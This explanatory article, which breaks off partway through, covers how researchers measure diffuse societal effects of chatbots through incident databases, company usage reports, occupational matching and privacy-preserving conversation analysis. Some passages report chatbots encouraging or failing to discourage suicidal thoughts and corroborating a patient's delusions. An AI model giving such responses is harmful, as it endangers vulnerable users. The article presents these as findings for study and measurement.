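# Measuring the Diffuse Societal Effects of Widely Deployed AI Systems

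## Diffuse effects and why they are hard to observe

A diffuse effect is a change spread over many people or institutions, too small or too scattered for any one observer to notice from their own position. Air pollution, for example, raises the number of heart attacks in a city, but no cardiologist can tell which patients would have stayed well in cleaner air. Researchers have begun to look for such effects from artificial intelligence (AI), especially from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use to look things up, draft letters, write software and talk through personal problems. The researchers look for changes in such things as how students learn, whom firms hire, where people seek medical advice and how much people talk to each other. Diffuse effects may be beneficial or harmful.

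Small changes matter because so many people use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use it, which leaves well over a billion who do. It calls the consequences "diffuse and systemic" and describes the science of measuring them as still emerging.

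### Two invented cases

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and it severely harms one user in 100,000, say by reinforcing a delusion, for a total of 10,000 people. Somebody will notice each case, such as a spouse, a psychiatrist or perhaps a lawyer, but they can't see how common such cases are. A doctor with 1,000 chatbot users among their patients should expect 0.01 cases, so most doctors will never see one, and a doctor who does cannot tell whether it is a freak event or one of 10,000.

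Suppose a chatbot leads each of its billion users to spend three minutes less a day talking with other people. Nobody would notice the change or trace it to the chatbot, and with no identifiable victim or date, there would be no incident to report. The total effect can still be large. Suppose daily talking time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 30 minutes, and people are considered isolated if they talk at least an hour a day less than the original average. The shift would raise the share of isolated people from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about six million more people among the billion users.

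The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued decades ago that many people at low risk may produce more cases of a disease than the few at high risk, as summarised in *Combating Disease Mongering*. He also distinguished the question of why a particular person falls ill from that of why one population has a higher rate of illness than another. The two questions can have different answers, and *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* treats this point as central to prevention.

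The two chatbot cases also require different methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-minute difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 3² people in each of two groups, or about 1,600 users and 1,600 non-users. Among 1,600 users, the expected number of one-in-100,000 harms is 0.016, so a survey large enough to detect the small shift would almost certainly include no case of the rare harm. A collection of lawsuits and news stories might include dozens of these rare cases, but it would never reveal the small shift.

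The boundary between the two is less clear than the example suggests. If chatbots raised the rate of an already common condition, such as depression, each extra case would be severe for the patient, but the increase would still be diffuse because the extra cases would look exactly like all the others.

### Incidents and failures

People can catalogue an incident because it has a date, a place and usually a victim. Some harms lack these features. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024), which draws on a public collection of reported harms, describes effects that emerge across thousands of people and may be "unobservable at the individual level". One example is a report that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to viewers who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed. In the Dutch childcare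 benefits scandal, by contrast, officials relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused identifiable families of fraud. Even in that case, the database's editors could not settle when the harm began or ended.

Another problem with using incident counts to find diffuse effects is that, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out, a raw count mixes up how readily people report a harm, how widely people use the system, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Databases built from news stories also favour sudden, dramatic events over chronic ones.

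Diffuse effects also differ from model failures, in which a system produces a wrong answer or behaves in a way its developer did not intend. Many failures have no effect because the user spots the error, and a system can change a society while working as designed. The chatbot in the three-minute example may be answering every question perfectly. For this reason, an essay in Lawfare argued for adding a "structural perspective" to discussions of AI accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes a comparison with fossil fuels, which warm the climate without malfunctioning and without anyone misusing them. Failures and diffuse effects overlap when a system with a small error rate has millions of users, because thousands of people may each come to believe a minor falsehood.

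### Availability, use, exposure, effect, harm

Writers on AI's impact often slide between these five words, and much confusion about the numbers comes from the sliding.

- **Availability** means that a person could use an AI system.
- **Use** means that they do.
- **Exposure** means that AI reaches them, through their own use or someone else's.
- **Effect** means that something is different from what it would otherwise have been.
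- **Harm** means that the difference leaves somebody worse off.

A widely deployed AI system may go unused, or may not change how its users work. A company may buy chatbot licences for 1,000 staff, but only 400 may ever log in, and they may work exactly as before. People can also be exposed to AI without using it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research between personal exposure, which comes from a person's own use of AI, and ambient exposure, which comes from their surroundings. For example, an AI system may decide an insurance claim for someone who has never opened ChatGPT.

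Mengesha and colleagues use "exposure" more narrowly, to mean the opportunity for a particular harm to occur, and their example shows why it should be counted separately. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024, and 12 million in 2025, while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also estimated that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of conversations with bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, but the number rose by two thirds because exposure tripled.

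These figures are rough, partly because they assume that what OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT holds for its competitors. Mengesha and colleagues call the bad responses "harm", but under the five-way distinction above they are only exposure. Some users will have ignored them, and the estimate doesn't measure what happened to any user afterwards.

### Who holds which fragment

Companies that provide chatbots have records of the conversations but not of what happens in users' lives outside them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was weakening people's own judgement, and it reports disempowerment *potential*. Some users appeared to adopt AI-scripted personal messages word for word, but a chat log cannot establish whether a friendship survived the message.

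Statistical agencies have the opposite problem. They count jobs and wages in detail but mostly don't know which workers use AI. Survey researchers can ask about both AI use and outcomes, but they learn only what people notice, remember and are willing to tell a stranger, which would not include the missing three minutes.

Psychiatric researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The team could find only what staff had written down, and part of the rise in recorded cases over time probably reflects staff growing more alert to the technology. Even clinicians who know a patient's case well may not be able to isolate the chatbot's part in it. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*,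 the clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and called for population studies to find out how common such harm is.

Fragmentary evidence can still give early warning. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists first reported on the issue. Because Reddit users choose whether to post, the rise is a reason to measure how many users are affected, but it doesn't provide an estimate.

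Combining the fragments is the obvious remedy, but it has mostly not happened. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. They also note that governments require companies to report data on drugs and pollution that outside researchers can use, whereas AI companies control the data needed to study their products.

### Five basic ideas

*Prevalence* is the share of a stated population that shows some condition in a stated period. It depends on which population is counted. If 100 people have 1,000 conversations in a week, and two of them have five worrying conversations each, the prevalence is 2% of users and 1% of conversations. The Danish figures give about 7 patients in 10,000. This is not the prevalence of chatbot harm among psychiatric patients who use chatbots, because many of the 54,000 patients may never have used one and an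 unknown number of cases were never recorded in the notes.

*Selection* is a systematic difference between the people observed and the population the conclusion is about. Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI's health effects from company logs to studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. A larger log does not fix this, because it still leaves out non-users. Selection also makes it hard to separate cause from effect. If lonely people seek out chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier than average even if the chatbot has no effect on them.

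An *exposure score* estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. If a bookkeeper's job consists of ten equally important tasks and AI could help with seven, a simple score would be 0.7. Despite its name, the score is closer to a measure of availability than of exposure in the sense above, because a bookkeeper with a score of 0.7 may work for a firm that bans chatbots.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people, or the same economy, without the AI systems. Every claim about an effect is a comparison with the counterfactual, which nobody can observe. Researchers have to approximate it, usually by using people or places less exposed to AI.

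*Difference-in-differences* is a common way to build a comparison. For example, two groups of occupations might start with 100 jobs each. Employment then falls to 90 in the group with high exposure scores and rises to 105 in the group with low scores. The changes are −10 and +5, so the gap between them is 15 jobs. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of anything that hit both groups alike, such as a change in interest rates.

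It is tempting to say that AI removed 15 jobs. The calculation does not show that, because the same gap fits quite different histories:

| Jobs in each group without AI | AI's effect on exposed jobs | AI's effect on less exposed jobs | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| 100 | −10 | +5 | −5 |
| 90 | 0 | +15 | +15 |

In the middle row, some displaced workers might have moved into the other occupations. In the bottom row, a recession would have cut both groups to 90 without AI, but AI created jobs in the less exposed group. All three histories produce 90 and 105, so the method gives only a relative effect, and even that is valid only if the two groups were on the same path to begin with. If the exposed occupations were already shrinking after a hiring boom, some or all of the 15-point gap has nothing to do with AI. This problem recurs in the debate over young workers'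 employment.

### How little anyone has measured

Much of the early writing on generative AI did not try to measure its effects. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on generative AI's harms to the information environment (roughly, news, search and social media). Over a third expressed the fear that AI would undermine democratic decision-making, but only nine claimed to measure any impact. All nine were one-off laboratory experiments on narrow topics, such as whether people could tell AI content from human content or whether seeing AI content affected their memory. Two more papers suggested ways to measure impact across a society.

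Diffuse effects are hard to observe partly because the feared outcomes have many possible causes. Lai and colleagues discuss false AI-generated information during natural disasters. Researchers can count who evacuated and who stayed, but people also stay because the order never reached them, because they have pets or because they cannot afford to leave. A researcher would have to account for all of these before attributing the decision to a chatbot. Often there is also no baseline, since few people kept systematic records of disinformation before generative AI arrived. Effects are far easier to measure in a hospital that logs each use of AI alongside each patient's outcome.

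The Carnegie count stops in 2024 and covers one field. Newer reviews of other fields find more data but similar gaps. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles. Of the 36 on dependence, 19 were correlational. The review found no randomised controlled trials, which would often be unethical in studies of harm. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) found that studies of well-being rarely examine cognitive effects or how people feel about their lives, and that only 11% of environmental studies deal with indirect, long-run consequences. The lack of measured effects in this literature is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

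Most of the existing evidence comes from four types of method. In company usage reports, providers publish totals of how many people use their products and what they use them for. Privacy-preserving analysis of conversations uses software to sort private chats into categories, so that researchers can study the totals without reading the chats. In surveys, researchers question people or firms, and in panel surveys they question the same ones repeatedly. Economists use labour statistics to compare jobs and pay in occupations with high and low exposure scores, before and after AI tools spread.

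## What company usage reports count

Chatbot companies automatically collect usage telemetry, which is a record of how people use their products, including the conversations. To produce a usage report, a company samples these records, uses a model called a classifier to assign each conversation or message to a category, such as "writing", and publishes the totals.

So far, "use" has meant only that a person uses an AI system. To measure use, a company has to decide what to count. A student who asks a chatbot forty questions in an evening counts as one user, perhaps three conversations, and forty messages. A shop's software might send 10,000 customer emails to the same model overnight for sorting, which counts as 10,000 requests even though no person sends any of them.

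OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published usage reports. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard released a working paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025, which the company summarised in *How people are using ChatGPT*. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Signals, a regularly updated set of public data (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's Economic Index covers the use of its chatbot Claude. Anthropic (2026) published the *Economic primitives* edition in January, *Learning curves* (2026) in March and another edition in June. At Microsoft, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot.

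### Messages, conversations and people

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ten heavy users send 50 messages each, and 90 light users send two each. The heavy users are 10% of users but send 500 of the 680 messages, or about 74%. If heavy users' conversations have ten messages each and light users' have two, there are 140 conversations. The table shows how common two topics would look if only heavy users discussed them.

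| Topic | Share of users | Share of conversations | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a fictional companion (five heavy users, who do nothing else) | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| A recent break-up (all ten heavy users, one message each) | 10% | 7% | 1.5% |

Twice as many people bring up a break-up as role-play, but by messages it looks about 25 times rarer.

The share of messages on a topic doesn't show how many people raise it, which matters for one of the best-known findings of the 2025 ChatGPT study. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were games or role-play, and therefore lists the idea that AI is becoming our therapist and companion as a myth. At the time, about 700 million weekly users were sending some 2.5 billion messages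 a day, so 1.9% comes to roughly 330 million messages a week. If everyone who raised these matters sent five messages a week about them, that would be 66 million people, or more than 9% of users. At 50 messages each, it would be under 7 million, or about 1%.

OpenAI's announcement was imprecise about units. It described the study as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, but *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports a sample of 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. The announcement also reported topics as shares of "conversations" and users' intentions as shares of "messages", although all the classifiers worked on messages.

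Some figures do count people. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed 0.1% of users with recently created accounts and found that after six months they sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less informative than it sounds because it is a running total of every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can never fall.

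### What the percentages are out of

The 2025 study found that about 30% of ChatGPT messages on consumer plans were for work. This leaves out the accounts that employers buy for their staff. If 100 consumer messages include 30 about work, and employees send another 20 work messages through company accounts, the true share would be 50 out of 120, or 42%. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that its consumer figures understate total workplace and educational use. The same caveat applies to the most recent release, *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026.

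| Series | Unit | Shares are out of | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT study | A message | Messages on consumer plans | Business and education accounts, under-18s, people not logged in |
| Signals | A message | Messages on individual plans in a stated period | Enterprise accounts, the coding tool Codex, under-18s, people who opted out of training |
| Economic Index, chat | A conversation | Conversations in the sample period | Conversations flagged as possible safety violations |
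| Economic Index, API | One request and its reply | Requests sent by customers' software | The rest of the session |
| Copilot study | A conversation, divided among the work activities in it | US conversations, January to September 2024 | Other countries, Microsoft's other AI products |

(An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other software uses a model.)

Anthropic excludes flagged conversations from the Index, which is sensible in a study of economic activity because spam and abuse would distort the totals. It also dropped Wyoming and the Seychelles from its geographic comparisons because so much of their traffic was abusive. The Index is therefore an incomplete record of what people do with Claude, especially of harmful use.

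Even with a fixed population, it is easy to confuse the share of work messages that involve writing with the share of writing messages that are for work. In the ChatGPT study, writing made up about 40% of work messages. Work was about 30% of all messages, so work-related writing was about 12% of the total. Writing of every kind was 24%, so about half of writing messages were for work. Signals publishes both kinds of share in separate files.

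A category's share of messages can also fall while its use grows. Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total to over 70% in about a year, so the work share fell from 47% to about 30%. If total messages doubled over that year, the number of work messages rose by over a quarter. OpenAI says both kinds of use kept growing.

Signals ranks countries by messages per person. Haiti, for example, rose from 91st to 82nd in early 2026. OpenAI cautions that such changes show relative movement, not total use. A country can rise because use elsewhere grew more slowly or fell.

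### Which week, and which product

Until June 2026, each edition of the Economic Index used about a week of data. The January edition used a million consumer conversations and a million API requests from 13 to 20 November 2025, and the March edition used samples of the same size from 5 to 12 February 2026. Between the two editions, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of consumer conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributed part of the fall in coursework to students in some countries being on holiday in February. Many new, more casual users also joined around then. A reader can't tell from two separate weeks how much of the change was seasonal.

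Forecasts based on comparing single weeks are also unreliable. In January, Anthropic used a week in August and a week in November to estimate that use per person would even out across US states in two to five years, but warned that it had only three months of data. After adding one more sample, it revised the estimate to five to nine years.

Anthropic has since begun sampling conversations continuously, so it can track use by the hour. The June edition shows personal use rising from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes peak at about 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice at about 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Seven-day samples taken that week and a month later would therefore have given very different estimates of how often people use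 Claude for tax.

Product changes are harder to deal with than calendar effects because they alter what one unit contains. By February, many programmers had moved from the Claude chat window to Claude Code, a tool that does programming work with less supervision. Claude Code breaks a job into many small API requests, and Anthropic's classifier labels each as a separate task. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of chat conversations, partly because programmers had left. The drop partly reflects a wider range of uses, but a programmer who only switched tools would also have contributed to it. OpenAI's consumer data have the same gap because they leave out Codex, its coding tool.

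The June edition reports that when people write a blog post or article with Claude in the chat window or in Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median is a single human prompt. Somebody counting messages would conclude that the first group used AI 13 times as much, though each conversation produced one piece of writing.

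Anthropic now also sorts what each conversation produces into more than 30 categories. It found an output of some kind in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Counting outputs works better for new products than counting messages does, but it gives a two-line explanation the same weight as a 40-page report.

### What the labels mean

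OpenAI's classifier labels a message as work or personal based on the message and what came before it. The instructions, which OpenAI publishes with the Signals data, give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message that is probably not for work. That is a reasonable guess, but a beautician might ask the question for work. Unless the beautician has mentioned the job earlier in the conversation, the message will count as personal.

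A second classifier sorts messages by intention. In the 2025 study, 49% were "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something) and 11% were "expressing" (neither). In August 2026 the company published *From asking to doing*, whose title suggests a change over time. Its main supporting figure, however, is that people are more than twice as likely to be "doing" at work as outside work, which compares work messages with other messages and doesn't show a change over time. In the 2025 study, asking was the faster-growing category.

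Anthropic's best-known labels are *automation* and *augmentation*. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little discussion ("directive") or mainly passes back feedback until the task is done ("feedback loop"). It counts as augmentation if the user is learning about something, working through a task with Claude step by step, or asking it to check their work. On Claude.ai, augmentation led 56% to 41% in January 2025, automation was slightly ahead by August, and augmentation led again in November, 52% to 45%. Between August and November, Anthropic changed the model that does the labelling. It says such changes usually have modest effects, but the swing was only a few percentage points, so even a modest effect could account for some of it.

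In economics, automation usually means that a machine does work a person used to do. Anthropic's "automation" label describes only the style of a conversation. If a tenant has Claude translate a letter to the landlord that the tenant would otherwise have struggled to write in the landlord's language, the conversation counts as automation, although no translator has lost work. If an accountant works through a set of books with Claude, the conversation would count as augmentation, even though Claude might be doing work that a junior used to do.

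### Matching conversations to jobs

All three companies connect chats to the labour market through O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It breaks about 1,000 occupations into about 19,000 tasks, and groups these tasks into about 2,000 detailed, 332 intermediate and 41 general work activities. Mechanics and network engineers, for example, share the intermediate activity "Diagnose system or equipment problems".

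The companies use the O*NET database differently. Anthropic has a model search down a hierarchy for the specific task that best fits a conversation. OpenAI's classifier picks one of the 332 intermediate activities, or none. Tomlinson and colleagues looked for every intermediate activity that applied. Their model summarised a conversation in the style of an O*NET entry, ranked all 332 activities by how close their wording was to the summary, and then judged whether each one applied, 20 at a time. A conversation that matched four activities counted as a quarter of a conversation for each.

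They also listed the activities in each conversation twice, once for what the user was trying to achieve and once for what the chatbot did. When somebody asks how to fix a leaking tap, the user is trying to repair something, but the chatbot is teaching. A report that recorded only the user's goal would wrongly suggest that the AI was doing the repair. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had no activity in common.

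A match means that a chat resembles part of a job, but the person typing may not have that job, or any job. In one of OpenAI's examples, its classifier files the message "french revolution causes" under researching historical or social issues. A historian might type that, but so might a student writing an essay. Educational instruction and library work was the second-largest occupational group in Anthropic's January edition, at 15% of chat conversations, but much of it was people getting help with coursework, so many of the users were presumably students rather than teachers.

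Anthropic also reports that 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in conversations with Claude. This too is a running total across editions, and a task needs only 15 conversations in a sample of a million to count. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, did a similar calculation on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and found that 0.4% of occupations had three quarters of their tasks represented, compared with Anthropic's 4%. Their data came from different users and mostly older models, and they had to lower the threshold to suit a smaller sample, so neither figure refutes the other. But the tenfold gap suggests that the measure depends heavily on whose chats are included and what threshold the researcher chooses.

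Tomlinson and colleagues went a step further and calculated an *AI applicability score* for each occupation, which is an exposure score that draws on actual use. For each of an occupation's activities they multiplied three numbers:

- the weight of the activity in the job;
- its completion rate, meaning the share of matching conversations in which the chatbot finished the task;
- its scope share, meaning the share in which the chatbot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.

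They then added up the results, ignoring any activity that made up less than 0.05% of Copilot use.

A hypothetical job consists of writing (weight 0.5), answering customers (0.3) and moving stock (0.2). If writing has a completion rate of 80% and a scope share of 60%, it adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. Answering customers, at 90% and 50%, adds 0.135. Moving stock hardly appears in the chats and adds nothing. The total is about 0.38, the same score as media and communication workers, the highest-scoring group in the study. Home health aides and nursing assistants scored 0.04.

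Because of the cut-off, the invented job's score would drop from 0.38 to 0.24 if answering customers fell from 0.06% of Copilot use to 0.04%, even if the chatbot still did that task just as well. Tomlinson and colleagues say that for this reason the ranking of occupations means more than the scores themselves. Average scores rose over the nine months they studied, mainly because people used Copilot for a wider variety of tasks.

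They also warn against reading a high score as a forecast of job losses, and give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. The number of tellers still rose, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The data are also from 2024, and the models have improved greatly since. Even so, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the scores in its categories of AI exposure.

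### Success and time saved, judged from the transcript

Anthropic's "economic primitives" are basic measurements that Claude makes by answering set questions about each transcript. They cover how complex the task was, what skills it called for, whether it was for work, coursework or personal use, how much Claude decided for itself, and whether the task succeeded. Anthropic describes them as directionally accurate but says none is exact or definitive.

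Success is the hardest of these to judge from a transcript. A user might ask whether a home office is tax-deductible, get a confident wrong answer, say thanks and leave, and the transcript would look like a success. Another user copies some code, finds that it works and never comes back to say so. A third finds that the code fails and pastes the error message into the chat, which gives the classifier evidence of the outcome that the other two transcripts lack.

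Success rates for different kinds of task may be hard to compare because mistakes come to light sooner in some than in others. In the November data, Claude rated 78% of conversations about managing everyday life as successful, but only 61% of those about software development. Software is probably harder, as Anthropic suggests. But software mistakes also tend to show up within minutes, often in the same conversation, whereas bad advice about a quarrel with a sister may not come to light for months. Claude also rated 67% of chat conversations as successful, compared with 49% of API requests. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can correct Claude as they go. But the API figure covers one exchange at a time, so an error that the software fixed at the next step would still count as a failure.

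Anthropic checked such ratings against human judgement on a small set of transcripts, but people reading a transcript have much the same information as the model. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a test of their completion classifier that used kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two human readers barely agreed on whether the chatbot had finished the job, with a kappa of 0.25, and the classifier scored 0.29 with one reader and 0.12 with the other. Averages may be more reliable than single ratings, since activities with high completion rates also tended to get more thumbs-up from users.

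To estimate time saved, Claude guesses how long a task would take a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. For chat conversations in November, the averages were 3.1 hours and 15 minutes, an apparent saving of nearly three hours. Anthropic found that such estimates correlate with the actual time taken on software tasks. However, they leave out the time users spend checking the answer afterwards, and they assume that a professional would otherwise have done the whole task from scratch. A user who spent 15 minutes with AI but would have adapted last year's document in 20 has saved only five minutes, and a user who would otherwise not have done the task has saved no time, though they may still benefit from the result.

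Anthropic combined these guesses with wages to calculate that current use of Claude implied an extra 1.8 percentage points of US labour productivity growth a year for a decade. Scaling the savings down by the success rate cut this to 1.2 points for chat and 1.0 for the API. The choice of which tasks to include affects the result more. The calculation includes only tasks that appear at least 200 times in the million conversations, and Anthropic explains in a footnote that it chose this cut-off because it reproduces the result of an earlier, smaller study. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would have given about 5 points a year.

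### What voluntary reports are good for

Despite these problems, company reports have strengths that no other source matches. They come out quickly. OpenAI's release of 26 October 2026 included messages sent in September. Their samples are also large enough to pick up rare topics, since a topic found in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 100 times in a million. Finally, they record what people did rather than what they remember doing. Few people could tell a survey interviewer that they ask a chatbot about sleep at 5 a.m., and Somerstep and colleagues point to evidence that people under-report their use of AI when asked.

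The company that publishes a usage report decides what to ask, which period to cover and how finely to break down the results, and outsiders can rarely rerun the count. The company also has a stake in the results. When OpenAI announced the 2025 study, it said that the findings supported its belief that "access to AI should be treated as a basic right".

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic designed these series to look for harm, and their categories sometimes hide distinctions a researcher would need. The ChatGPT study reported separate figures for personal reflection and role-play. The Signals data that OpenAI released in February 2026 used the same fine-grained classifier but merged both with small talk into one published category, "self-expression". Messages like "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" and "Hola", both samples from OpenAI's instructions to the classifier, therefore fall into the same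 category in the public data.

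## How conversations are analysed without anyone reading them

The conversations behind these reports cover illnesses, debts, quarrels and business plans. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 10% of Claude conversations contain information that could identify a person, an organisation or a small group. Companies use *privacy-preserving analytics* to study conversations while limiting what anyone can learn about a particular person.

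Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described a design in which a language model reads the conversations so that staff don't have to. The designs protect the model's answers in different ways, so the public has to take different things on trust.

### Clio's clusters

Anthropic built Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights, partly to find uses and abuses of Claude that nobody had thought to look for. An analyst chooses a sample of conversations and a question, such as what the user wanted done. The software then goes through six steps:

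1. Claude reads each conversation and answers the question in a sentence, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Another model converts each sentence into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that works like a map reference. Sentences with similar meanings get nearby positions.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the positions into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each sentence to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its sentences, and repeats until the clusters settle.
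4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Such a minimum is an *aggregation threshold*.
5. Claude reads a sample of the sentences in each surviving cluster and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details.
6. Claude checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this with chats from WildChat, a public collection whose users agreed to share their conversations. One person wanted a caption for a clip that urged small businesses to use video marketing. Claude's one-sentence summary described a caption about the benefits of digital marketing, losing the detail that the clip was about video. The summary was grouped into a cluster titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". An analyst would see the cluster's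 title, description and number of conversations, but not the request. Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

Anthropic staff had to read some conversations to check Clio's accuracy. They compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which left out some of the topics. Staff also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

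In a larger test, Claude wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's reluctance to write or discuss such material. Even so, a researcher looking for harm should expect accuracy closer to 84%. Real conversations are also messier than the invented ones, each of which Claude wrote to fit a single topic. Anthropic now estimates that about 10% of conversations in the Claude app span several topics, but Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster.

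For the privacy test, a model scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the share scoring 1 or 2 fell from about 10% in the raw text to 1.5% in the one-sentence summaries. No cluster description scored 3 or below.

This is a good result, but the sample is smaller than it looks. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, the figure Tamkin and colleagues use to estimate costs, 5,000 conversations would make only about 50 clusters. Finding no leaks in 50 clusters is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. In a separate test, the scoring model correctly classified 98% of 1,237 examples, about half of which contained made-up private details. However, if a model overlooks a private detail when it writes a description, a similar model checking that description may miss it too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at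 different stages could be correlated in this way.

The public therefore has to trust that Claude follows its privacy instructions and that Anthropic runs Clio as described. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that staff use a different version for safety work, with results they can trace to individual accounts. That version has no aggregation thresholds or final privacy check, and only a small number of staff can access it. It has helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam, although none of their conversations broke the rules individually.

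### OpenAI's classifiers and clean room

OpenAI's researchers choose their categories in advance rather than deriving them from the data. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, software for the Signals data first removes identifying details from a message and separates it from the user's account. A small model, gpt-5-mini, then labels the message from fixed lists. The model can see up to ten earlier messages in the conversation, and at most 5,000 characters of each message.

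David Deming explained the ten-message limit in his newsletter, forklightning. A single message often makes no sense without context, but many people use ChatGPT in one never-ending conversation that jumps between topics, so a label for the whole conversation would mean little. The researchers therefore label single messages, using some context. They could not read ChatGPT users' messages, so they compared the classifiers with human judgement on WildChat.

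The 2025 ChatGPT study also matched labels to users' occupations, and the combined data is more sensitive than either part alone. The team therefore used a data clean room, a secure system in which researchers can run calculations on combined records without viewing or copying them. It accepted only queries approved in advance and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. In the study's table of occupations and work activities, an "X" marks each cell with too few observations to meet the privacy standard.

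A threshold of 100 doesn't protect everyone in a group of more than 100. Suppose one query in a clean room shows that 40 of a town's 130 users asked about debt, and a second query, which excludes the mayor, shows that 39 of 129 did. Both groups are above the threshold, but subtracting one result from the other shows that the mayor asked about debt. A reviewer who checks the queries beforehand can prevent this, but only if they notice what the two results would reveal together.

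Clusters have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The tool suppresses the remaining category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one highly frustrated user. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

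OpenAI's design requires the public to trust the company's software to remove identifying details and its reviewers to catch dangerous queries. Outsiders can test the published classifier instructions on public chats, but they can't check the labels on the private messages counted in the totals.

### Google's sealed processors

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system meant to prevent even Google from seeing the user data being analysed. Google uses it to learn whether people use Recorder, a speech transcription app on its Pixel phones, for business meetings, reminders, notes to themselves or something else.

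The system depends on *trusted execution environments*, which are sealed-off areas of a processor. The hardware encrypts whatever is inside, so that the owner of the computer cannot read it, and it can produce signed evidence of which program is running there. The data pass through five steps:

1. The phone of a user who has switched on a data-sharing setting encrypts some transcripts. It uploads them with a list of the programs that may process them.
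2. A key-management program, which runs in its own sealed environment, checks that the program requesting the data is on the list and is also running in a sealed environment. Only then does it release the decryption key.
3. Inside, a small language model called Gemma 3 sorts each transcript into a category.
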